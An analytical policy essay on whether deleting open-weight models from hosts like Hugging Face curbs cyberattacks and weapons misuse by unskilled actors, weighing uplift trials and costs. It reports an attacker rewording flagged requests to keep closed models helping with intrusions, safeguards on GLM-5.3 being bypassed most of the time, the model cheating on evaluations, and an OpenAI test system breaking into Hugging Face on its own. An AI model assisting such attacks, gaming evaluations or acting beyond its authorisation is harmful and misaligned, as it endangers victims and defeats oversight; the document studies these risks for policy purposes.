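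The European Union has taken a similar approach. Its ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent was due to take effect on 2 December 2026, and it also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards against doing so. Such a ban can apply to general image editors that run in a browser, which deleting specialised models does not affect.

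## Do takedowns reduce cyberattacks by unskilled attackers?

Unlike harm from sexual deepfakes, harm from cyberattacks may not fall in proportion to the number of people a takedown stops. Attackers vary widely in skill, and those who give up may be the least dangerous. Any attacker who looks can also find a company's unprotected server, so stopping some attackers may not protect the company.

Suppose 300 attackers each have an independent 1% chance of finding a particular unprotected server before its owner fixes it. The chance that at least one finds it is 95% (1 − 0.99^300). If a takedown stops half of them, the chance is still 78%. If each attacker has only a 0.01% chance, stopping half of them cuts the risk almost in half, from 3.0% to 1.5%. Takedowns therefore help least when a victim's weaknesses are easy to find, and automated tools that search exhaustively make more weaknesses easy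 to find.

Language models have also made unskilled attackers more dangerous. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes how a young man in Ethiopia used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. OALABS, a research group that obtained his files, found that he gave vague instructions and left most of the technical work to the models. He was careless enough to edit his own CV on the server he was attacking from. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten violations of their usage policies, and each time he reworded the request and continued.

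Taking down an open-weight model would not have stopped this attacker, since he didn't use one. Uren thinks the attacker could easily have done the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, but cites no test of this.

### What the official warnings establish

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) linked open-weight models to real attacks in its blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026). It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency blamed freely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks are programs that let a language model plan and carry out a break-in with little supervision. The resellers presumably sell access to closed models without the developers' permission.

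The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks make attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but they are also noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily for now.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, reports AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. Many of the recent attacks used a framework called ARTEX. The title uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because a presidential order requires it, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). Skinner also reports that the US cybersecurity agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated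 AI tools.

Neither the NCSC's warning nor the FBI's shows where the attackers got their models. The NCSC doesn't say how many used open models and how many went to resellers, and the FBI describes the attackers' software and behaviour without naming a model. Attackers who buy resold access to a closed model, or pay a company to run an open one, don't need to download anything. A takedown adds friction only for attackers who still have to download the weights themselves, and they could be most of the people behind the rise or hardly any.

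Prices suggest that many unskilled attackers rent access to open-weight models rather than buy the hardware to run them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, calculated the cost of having a model work through a long simulated attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts one run at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models, at the developers' advertised prices. Hegghammer estimated that a private set-up for a model like GLM-5.3 costs at least £30,000.

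We also can't tell from the warnings how much of the rise comes from unskilled people. Martin reports an earlier FBI warning that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using ARTEX. If skilled groups are working faster, friction aimed at beginners will leave many of the attacks unaffected.

### ARTEX after it left GitHub

The nearest thing to a recent test of a takedown in hacking is the removal of ARTEX, which is a program rather than a model. It was released in July 2026 as an open-source tool for organisations to test their own defences, and attackers were abusing it within weeks. It disappeared from GitHub on 8 October. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, reported that the original author may have removed it, and spoke to several people who were still offering it to anyone.

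Researchers can count the ARTEX control panels that careless users leave visible on the internet. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarises an article in The Hacker News, reports 8,427 exposed panels between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the takedown. That is more than 1,100 new panels a week after the takedown, compared with fewer than 100 a week before.

The takedown did not contain ARTEX. In *ARTEX*, Lake (2026) found 1,465 machines with exposed panels in early November. The takedown may still have slowed the spread, because use was growing anyway and the attacks brought the tool a great deal of publicity. Nobody knows how many panels would have appeared if the original page had stayed up. Many of the people running these panels weren't criminals, since security researchers also installed the tool to study it. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made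 ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the exposed copies were used alongside other malicious tools.

Model weights should be somewhat easier to contain than ARTEX. ARTEX's code is small and runs on any cheap server. A large model needs far more storage to copy and far more expensive hardware to run, so fewer volunteers will offer it to strangers. But a framework like ARTEX needs a language model and can use whichever one is available, so an attacker can switch to another model if one is deleted.

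### GLM-5.3, from delayed release to deleted copy

In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company had deliberately trained the model on such tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. On a test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, ahead of the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, it ranked third among the models Z.ai tried, behind those two.

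During the delay, selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 in controlled conditions while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. Baptista and Chen list three kinds of safeguards: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the weights, and other people can undo it. Z.ai conceded that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

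The weights came out in late August, after a delay of only two weeks. During the delay, practically no one outside the programme could get them, however skilled, because there were no copies to find. No takedown after release can do that. But two weeks is a short time to repair the world's software. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

On 29 September, Anthropic published its tests of the model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. In other results that Stokel-Walker reports, GLM-5.3 built a working attack on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and a version without its safety restrictions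 complied with every harmful request. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it has an interest in showing that an open rival is dangerous. But AISI had also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

In a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multi-stage attacks but broke its instructions in other tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). An expert might notice when a model has cheated, but a beginner probably wouldn't.

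In early October, Hugging Face deleted the GLM-5.3 version that its publisher had marketed for offensive hacking. The publisher's remaining GLM-5.3 version refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests, by the publisher's account, and the publisher advertises an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Another account offers a GLM-5.3 version described as built for offensive cybersecurity, and its makers say they tested it by producing working malware. Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. It is debatable whether the rules cover a model that has only lost its safeguards, but there is little doubt that they cover one whose makers say it has produced working malware.

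The deletion probably stopped almost nobody. Similar versions stayed up, and the original GLM-5.3 would do most of what the deleted version did for anyone who knew a simple way around its safeguards.

### Is keeping models from criminals a lost cause?

Alan Woodward accepts that determined criminals can remove the safeguards themselves, but he objects to mass distribution because it makes a host "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He calls for "some conversations" with hosts such as Hugging Face, but not for a ban.

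The best support for Woodward is 10a Labs' finding that even programmers who build on uncensored models mostly choose the easiest to install. Beginners can also use labels such as "for offensive hacking" to decide which model to choose.

Uren, writing in Lawfare two months before GLM-5.3 came out, argues that stopping bad actors from getting dangerous models is "an unwinnable battle". Open models are already good enough for routine hacking, and they improve quickly. Safeguards help little, because a criminal's requests look the same as those of a professional authorised to test a company's defences. Uren concludes that governments should prepare for everyone to have a powerful hacking model, and focus on securing computer systems.

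Uren is probably right that nobody can keep these models from all criminals, but keeping them from some can still be worthwhile. Uren argues along these lines for police action against criminal services in the same newsletter. Many of those services return within months, Uren writes, but the police should keep disrupting them because each disruption wastes criminals' time and makes them trust one another less. Models are harder to suppress because a downloaded copy needs no server that the police could seize. Takedowns of models should therefore achieve less, but this doesn't show that they would achieve nothing.

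His point about intent applies less to models that people advertise for attacks. A single request reveals little about the requester's intent, but a publisher who promotes a model's ability to write malware provides some of that missing context, though legitimate testers also use the phrase "offensive security". A host could ask such a publisher to verify its users or remove the claims, and delete the model if the publisher refused.

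Taking down models doesn't compete with securing computer systems, because different people do the work. A hospital's own staff update its software, and a moderator at Hugging Face can delete a few model pages in minutes. The two would conflict only if governments or companies treated the deletion as a reason to put off the updates.

### How soon does another model arrive?

In July 2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

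The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that need more than ten years' experience. AISI gave each model five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February. The upper figure comes from simulated networks. On one of them, a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The networks also lack the active defenders of a well-protected company.

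The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agrees with the lower figure. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model's hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6. AISI would not predict whether open models could repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. GLM-5.3 arrived less than five months later, and Fasano and colleagues treat it as comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks, so the gap doesn't seem to have widened.

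The effect of a takedown depends on the gap between the deleted model and the next-best open one, which AISI's results allow us to estimate roughly. If every host had deleted GLM-5.2 and all its copies on the day it came out, attackers could still have used DeepSeek V4-Pro, which matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks. Opus 4.5 is two to three months older than Opus 4.6, so on those tasks the deletion would have set attackers back by two to three months of progress. The setback would have been larger on the simulated network, where V4-Pro did noticeably worse.

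Even that setback would have ended about ten weeks later, when GLM-5.3 came out. By Commey's formula, a new model after ten weeks cuts the average delay to 2.2 months for an unskilled attacker whose search takes two years on average, and to 0.9 months for a skilled attacker whose search takes one month on average. The unskilled attacker's delay is then less than three times as long as the skilled attacker's, instead of 24 times.

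Delaying attackers briefly can still help just after a release, when a model can find flaws that nobody has repaired. But a takedown will usually come too late, because people download a prominent model in its first days. Holding the weights back for those weeks, as Z.ai did, is a better way to create the delay.

Unskilled attackers may not need the best model. The attackers the NCSC described exploited familiar weaknesses, and the man in Ethiopia broke into 14 companies with models that are no longer among the best. If an older open model is good enough to attack such targets, deleting the newest one won't protect them. A host would have to remove a whole generation of models, including many that nobody considers dangerous by current standards.

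This could change if new models let beginners break into well-defended systems. On 1 December the NCSC warned of another jump in ability among the best models, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two models had solved the hardest simulated network AISI has built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. If open models stay four to seven months behind, they will reach that level around April to July 2027. The first open model to do so might have no good open substitute for a while, and deleting it then would hinder attackers more than deleting GLM-5.2 would have.

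### What would defenders lose?

In July 2026, an AI system that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* reports that the system acted on its own and that Hugging Face's chief executive called the incident "very weird and unprecedented". So the attacker was a closed model, and GLM-5.2, an open one, helped contain it, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*.

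Developers can't easily tell an attacker from a defender, which explains both the problem that Uren describes and the closed models' refusal to help Hugging Face. Their safeguards allowed requests from a man who was robbing companies and blocked requests from a company that was under attack. A defender that runs an open model doesn't have to convince anyone that its intentions are good, and it can examine the stolen data and passwords involved in a break-in without sending them to another company.

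This is only one incident. If every host had deleted GLM-5.2 in June, the company could probably have managed with an older open model, just as an attacker could. Closed developers could also reduce the problem by giving trusted defenders versions that refuse less. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues write that its partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But such programmes choose their members, and small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software are the most likely to be left out. Z.ai argues that these groups need the tools too.

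Deleting an original model would probably hurt defenders more than attackers, at least until the next model arrived. A hospital or bank is unlikely to run a copy of a withdrawn model uploaded by an anonymous account, because its lawyers and security staff would object. Criminals don't need that approval, so the deletion would probably deter them less.

Deleting only the versions that people sell for attacks avoids most of this loss, because the original stays available. CAISI found that the original GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack on a known flaw. Both defenders and attackers can therefore do a good deal without an uncensored version.

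The options for a host look roughly like this. The entries are judgments, since nobody has measured these effects.

| What the host deletes | What attackers can still get there | Effect on unskilled attackers | Loss to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version sold for attacks | Similar versions, often from the same publisher | Almost none | Almost none |
| All versions sold for attacks | Uncensored versions without the label, and the original | Small | Small |
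| All uncensored versions | The original, with weak safeguards | Small to moderate | Some, for professional testers |
| The original and all its copies | Other open models, perhaps a few months behind | Moderate until the next release | Large |

Deleting all the versions sold for attacks would do little, but it is easy to justify because it would harm hardly anyone. Publishers could respond by removing the label and keeping the model, which would make it harder for beginners to tell which model to download, as happened when volunteers gave rescued celebrity models dull names. Deleting an original model like GLM-5.3 is much harder to justify on present evidence, because the benefit would last only weeks and defenders would lose a tool that at least one of them has needed in an emergency.

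Companies that run open models for customers could do more about unskilled attackers than a download site can, provided that most of these attackers rent access to models. These companies can close accounts, trace payments, and look for the rapid, repetitive activity that makes the current frameworks noisy. They are unlikely to catch everyone, given that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models flagged the man in Ethiopia only ten times in over 1,000 sessions. But closing his account would have interrupted the attacks, while deleting a download page would not have affected him.

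## Does catastrophic risk come mainly from capable actors?

The case against takedowns depends on the premise that catastrophes come mainly from capable actors. This is most plausible for biological and chemical weapons, because few people have the knowledge, equipment and patience to make them.

Three kinds of actor might use a model to cause catastrophic harm. A novice may have a general education but has never worked in the relevant field, and would need the model to fill the gaps. A trained individual or small group, such as a microbiologist with a grievance, already knows the field and would use the model more like a colleague. A state programme has its own laboratories, staff and budget. If the premise is right, trained people and states account for most of the catastrophic harm that open-weight models make possible, and novices for very little.

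### Developers plan for novices too

AI developers publish safety policies with thresholds for how dangerous a model must become before the developer adds stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* each have a lower and a higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

| Threshold | Whom the model would help | What they could make |
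|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | Weapons that are not novel |
| Anthropic, higher | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | Novel weapons |
| OpenAI, High | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "known biological or chemical threats" |
| OpenAI, Critical | "an expert" | A highly dangerous new threat |

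The quotations from Anthropic's policy come from the April 2026 version, which Zhang transcribed in a survey of twelve developers' policies. Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons in May "to better track the threat model of concern", and another version took effect in July.

Both lower thresholds include people whom critics of takedowns would call low-skill, and they have practical consequences. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Google DeepMind's policy, which Zhang also transcribed, identifies actors with low to medium resources as likely to gain the most from a model.

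Developers take novices seriously, but that doesn't mean novices account for most of the risk. A capability threshold describes what a model could help people do, not how many people would try it. Developers may also focus on novices because refusals and account bans work best on them.

OpenAI's definition also uses the wrong baseline for decisions about takedowns. Its full wording, quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, but a host deciding whether to delete a model needs to compare it with what people could still get afterwards. A model might easily reach the High level by the 2021 standard while adding nothing to today's risk if an equally good one is available on the same site.

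Developers of open-weight models, which no one can withdraw after release, have published the least about which attackers they worry about. Zhang found that major ones, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly not described these attackers in public.

### Low-skill at what?

A "basic technical background" describes what people know, but not whether they can run a model, what they can afford or how long they will keep trying. Zhang distinguishes these using six attributes, which range from skill with AI to patience. Each has five levels, except infrastructure, which has four. This gives 12,500 possible combinations, many of which people could reasonably call "low-skill".

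One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology. This person works alone, has access to a shared university laboratory, has pursued their plan for several months and has less than $1,000 to spend. They know the biology well, which makes them a capable actor in the laboratory, but they are a low-skill user of AI who has hardly used it outside ordinary chat windows.

The example also shows how much one step in the ratings can matter. Zhang describes the researcher as having minimal experience with AI, but the accompanying rating is the second level, which is for people who can install and run a model themselves. A takedown might delay the researcher by an evening at that level, but could end their interest in open-weight models altogether at the level below. In either case, they could not buy the hardware for a large model with less than $1,000, so they would have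 to use a small one or pay a company to run a large one.

Zhang suggests that a model would help such a researcher more with planning and logistics than with biology, but nobody has good evidence on how large that help would be. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that trials with teams of experts are much harder to run than trials with novices, because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer oversight. Most of the evidence therefore concerns novices, although the critics' premise is mainly about trained people.

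### Who has attempted such attacks?

The best-known attacks support the critics. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated salad bars with bacteria from their own medical laboratory. About 750 people fell ill and nobody died. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose members included trained scientists, released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Zhang puts the cost of the sect's programme at about $69 million in 2026 dollars. In 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory had sent them.

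All these attackers had a laboratory, and most had training or money as well. Ordinary terrorists have much less. Zhang cites a study of 40 plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000.

But three cases are few, and all of them happened long before language models were available to help. Untrained people who wanted such a weapon mostly made little progress, so they rarely appear in the historical record. If a model could take them further, past attacks would be a poor guide to who is dangerous now.

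### What novices have managed with a model's help

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together imitated the laboratory work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

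The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous questions. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, then had to work out for themselves what to do and which of the available supplies to use. The assessors did not know who had used a model.

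Having a model made no detectable difference to the main result. Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, and so did five people without (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

The secondary results look somewhat better for the models. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without. The group with models reached that goal about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people succeeded with a model than without. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

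Hardly anyone finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. On the other hand, the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, join the separate tasks into one project or work in secret.

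The models are now well over a year old, which matters because their bad advice seems to have caused many of the failures. In one core task, participants had to choose materials on a computer and then combine them by hand. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, 56 appeared to have asked for the right ones, but only 12 succeeded. A lack of hands-on skill therefore looked like the main obstacle.

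In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. Many participants had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%, rather than 21%. The true rate for all participants may be lower, because people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. Newer models can correct bad advice much more easily than poor laboratory technique, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

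Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that people can learn basic laboratory skills in weeks, that expert judgement takes years, and that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only the basic skills. The trial partly supports their argument, since more than half of the participants without a model learned to grow cells. But over 90% of both groups failed to finish the core tasks in eight weeks, so combining even basic skills is evidently hard.

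Novices gain much more when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 people and found that novices with models answered difficult biology questions about four times as accurately as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were using them badly.

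In the same study, almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards, and they mainly used closed models. Their test questions were less alarming than open requests for a weapon, and developers have since strengthened their filters. But if novices can get much of the same help from closed models, taking down an open model does less to keep that help from them, which weakens the case for takedowns.

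Amazon ran a larger trial with the consultancy Nemesys Insights, this time using written plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) collected attack plans from 527 people with little or no training in the relevant field. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. In the first three categories, participants played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Some planned with an unreleased Amazon model, some used only the internet, and others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

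Gupta and colleagues counted the uplift as material only if the model improved both new and revised plans by a statistically significant amount and at least a tenth of the scale. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The biological plans showed the least uplift. By the lowest of the experts' average estimates, a biological plan made with the model had a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, compared with 11% for a chemical plan and 21% for a radiological one. These percentages are guesses about plans that nobody tried to carry out, so they are better for comparing the fields than for estimating the danger.

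The standard is strict, since a model that only helped people revise their plans would not meet it. The participants were also less qualified than some of the people covered by Anthropic's lower threshold. That policy counts someone with a biology degree as having a "basic technical background", but the biological trial excluded such people.

In response to the radiological result, Amazon retrained the model and updated its content filter, and the new version stayed below the thresholds in a second round of tests. As with GLM-5.3, neither safeguard would be secure if the weights were public.

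Before any of these trials, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded from a series of examples in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Hong and colleagues provide better evidence about novices because they measured what people did with a model's advice. Trained people might make better use of the same advice because they would notice more of its mistakes.

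The results probably apply to the open-weight models of the time as well. Zhang cites OpenAI's finding in August 2025 that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. It is harder to say what novices could do with the open-weight models of late 2026, because no comparable laboratory trial of them has appeared.

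Trials will probably always lag behind the models. Hong and colleagues' trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. METR proposes running a trial about every six months to check the results of quicker tests. It accepts that this works only if a developer can still tighten the safeguards after a bad result. A host could respond to a bad result by taking down an open-weight model, but many of the people who wanted the model would already have it.

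### How much of the risk could novices account for?

If later models help novices substantially, novices could account for most of the risk. In Righetti's scenario of AI coaching, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises sevenfold. If the whole increase came from people who weren't capable without coaching, they would account for six sevenths of the total.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the people who predicted the laboratory trial's results thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift for novices. If novices became five times as likely to succeed and nobody else's chances changed, the total risk would double only if novices had accounted for a quarter of it before the change. They would account for five eighths afterwards.

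Both calculations probably overstate the novices' share, because a model that could coach a beginner through such a project would presumably also help a trained person. They also assume a level of uplift that no laboratory trial has found. Capable actors therefore probably cause most of the risk from the models that researchers have tested on novices. That may well be false of a much better model, which is the kind people would most want to take down.

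### Would a serious attacker give up over a dead link?

Critics can accept all this and still argue that a takedown would mostly stop novices who would have failed anyway. Anyone persistent enough to get through the months of failed attempts that a biological weapon takes would not have given up because a download link was dead. On this view, a takedown would hardly affect anyone who was going to succeed, so it doesn't matter whether most of the risk comes from novices or experts.

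The laboratory trial makes this argument more convincing. Participants were paid by the hour for lawful work in a laboratory set up for them, yet 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions, and only nine finished the core tasks. For most people, finding a mirror must be far easier than finishing those tasks. The effect on a takedown's value can be large. In the invented example, it reduced the share of risk that a takedown removes from 32% to 7%.

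However, the argument assumes that people who persist in a laboratory would persist equally with software. Zhang's graduate researcher might spend months on an experiment but not know how to run a model from its weights. There is weak, indirect evidence that the two abilities are separate. Among Hong and colleagues' participants, those who used the models most were not clearly better at growing cells, and previous experience with language models made no clear difference to how much the models helped. The evidence is weak because using a chatbot often does not show that someone can install a model.

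Running a model also requires less and less computing skill. Someone who can't install one can use a program that downloads it with a single command, ask an ordinary chatbot for instructions, or get help from a friend who doesn't know what it is for. A biologist who gives up at this point probably could run a model but doesn't expect it to be worth the trouble.

A takedown might also help by delaying people who eventually find a copy. Zhang cites figures on terrorist plots in the United States between 1980 and 2016. Of the 272 with usable dates, half took no more than 95 days to plan, and a quarter took at least 286. A month's delay would seriously disrupt many of the shorter plots. But a plot to build a biological weapon would almost certainly be among the longer ones, and the attacker could work on other parts of it while looking for a model. In the laboratory trial, people who had no model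 for the full eight weeks finished the core tasks about as often as people who had one. Delay would matter more if novices could not succeed without the model, or if the attacker's anger might fade, but nobody has measured either effect for a takedown.

Searching for a deleted model could expose a plotter. People who ask strangers for a copy leave messages that the police might later find, and a stranger's file may contain malware. But this is a weak reason for takedowns, because many curious and harmless people also look for uncensored models, so the search alone is hardly suspicious. Someone who finds a mirror through a search engine also doesn't need to speak to anybody.

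A plotter is more likely to be detected if the takedown pushes them towards a closed model. Its developer can see their requests, close the account and, in a serious case, alert the authorities, whereas nobody else sees what someone asks a model they run at home. A takedown that caused this switch could therefore do some good even if the closed model helped the plotter just as much. There is no evidence on how often plotters would switch.

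The best-supported answer is that weak barriers add up. In Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis, the 77 people with models dropped out of the task as follows.

| Stage | People who got this far | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the group with models | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

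No stage stopped more than about 60% of the people who reached it, but together the stages stopped 84% of participants. A weapons project has many more stages, including several the trial left out, such as obtaining materials. Defenders of takedowns can fairly say that a takedown adds another modest obstacle to the series.

How much a takedown would add depends on whom it stops. Suppose these 77 people first had to find a mirror, and a fifth of them gave up. If the quitters were a random fifth, the number who succeeded would fall from 12 to about ten. If all of them would have failed later anyway, 12 would still succeed. The trial shows that obstacles accumulate, but it can't show which case is more realistic because the participants never had to search for a model. The truth is probably between the two, and closer to the second, the critics' case, for a project that demands a lot of persistence,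 though better models may reduce the persistence needed.

### State programmes

Takedowns would deter almost no state programmes. A government interested in AI can save every important open-weight model on the day it comes out, for little more than the price of storage. If it missed one, a single employee could download it from a mirror and share it with the rest of the programme. The government could also use another open-weight model, train its own, or try to steal a closed one. Unlike a person acting on a grievance, a state programme can wait six months for the next release without losing its purpose.

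Models may still be useful to states. Zhang reports that Anthropic, after extensive testing in February 2026, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Opus 4.6 is a closed model, so Anthropic can still watch for such use and cut off the accounts. Developers can keep an open-weight model from a state only before they release it.

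Critics are therefore right about states, but that matters less for takedowns than it seems to. Several states could make these weapons long before language models existed, and whether they use them depends at least as much on politics and fear of retaliation as on technical help. A host still has to decide whether to delete a model that might help an individual, such as a chemist with a grudge, make them.

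## When is a partial barrier worth imposing?

Whether a host should take down a model depends on how much harm the takedown would prevent, what its downsides are, and how serious a downside is acceptable for a given reduction in harm. People who agree on every number can still disagree about the decision because they use different rules for weighing the downsides against the harm prevented.

### What a takedown costs

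Lawful users usually lose the most from a takedown. Tse and colleagues point out that researchers who study how a model works internally need its weights, which an ordinary programming interface doesn't provide. Other researchers need the same weights to check the results, so anyone who didn't save the model before its host deleted it may be unable to repeat the experiment. Safety testers also lose the chance to attack the model with the public tools criminals would use.

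Mirrors reduce these losses as well as the benefits of a takedown. But a takedown may well stop a larger share of lawful users than of malicious ones, because universities and hospitals are wary of copies uploaded by strangers. The loss could be serious for people who defend computer networks. It is much smaller if the host deletes only an altered version of a model and leaves the original up.

Enforcement takes work too. If a moderator needs five minutes to check a model's page, checking the 11,635 uncensored models and repackaged copies that 10a Labs counted on Hugging Face would take about 970 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one person. At the upload rate of early 2026, new ones would add nearly 100 hours a month. A large host can handle that workload. Finding the pages is harder, because uploaders can leave out the telltale labels. Casper and colleagues note that hosts can struggle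 to identify models that break their rules. Moderators will also delete some models by mistake and have to handle appeals.

Some publishers and users will move to hosts with fewer rules. This displacement already lowers the deterred share, so *c* should include only the extra harm at the new host. For example, someone looking for a deleted model may find worse ones there, or malware that the old host would have removed. There are no good figures on how often this happens.

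False assurance is the easiest drawback of a takedown to overlook. In the invented example with casual abusers and capable actors, the takedown prevented 1,000 of 21,000 units of harm, leaving 20,000. If officials then treat the risk as dealt with and relax other precautions, a 5% increase in the remaining harm would cancel the benefit. Nobody knows whether officials react this way to model takedowns. But when a takedown prevents only a small part of a large risk, even a slight relaxation of other precautions can increase the total harm.

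### Two tests with different answers

Suppose these costs total 2,000 units, while the takedown prevents 1,000 units of harm. Under a plain cost-benefit test, the host should leave the model up because the costs exceed the benefit.

British safety law is more demanding. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase that the Court of Appeal interpreted in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Lord Justice Asquith said that the mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could refuse a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them.

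The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still uses this definition. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable") explains that a measure can be required even when its costs exceed its benefits. Spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

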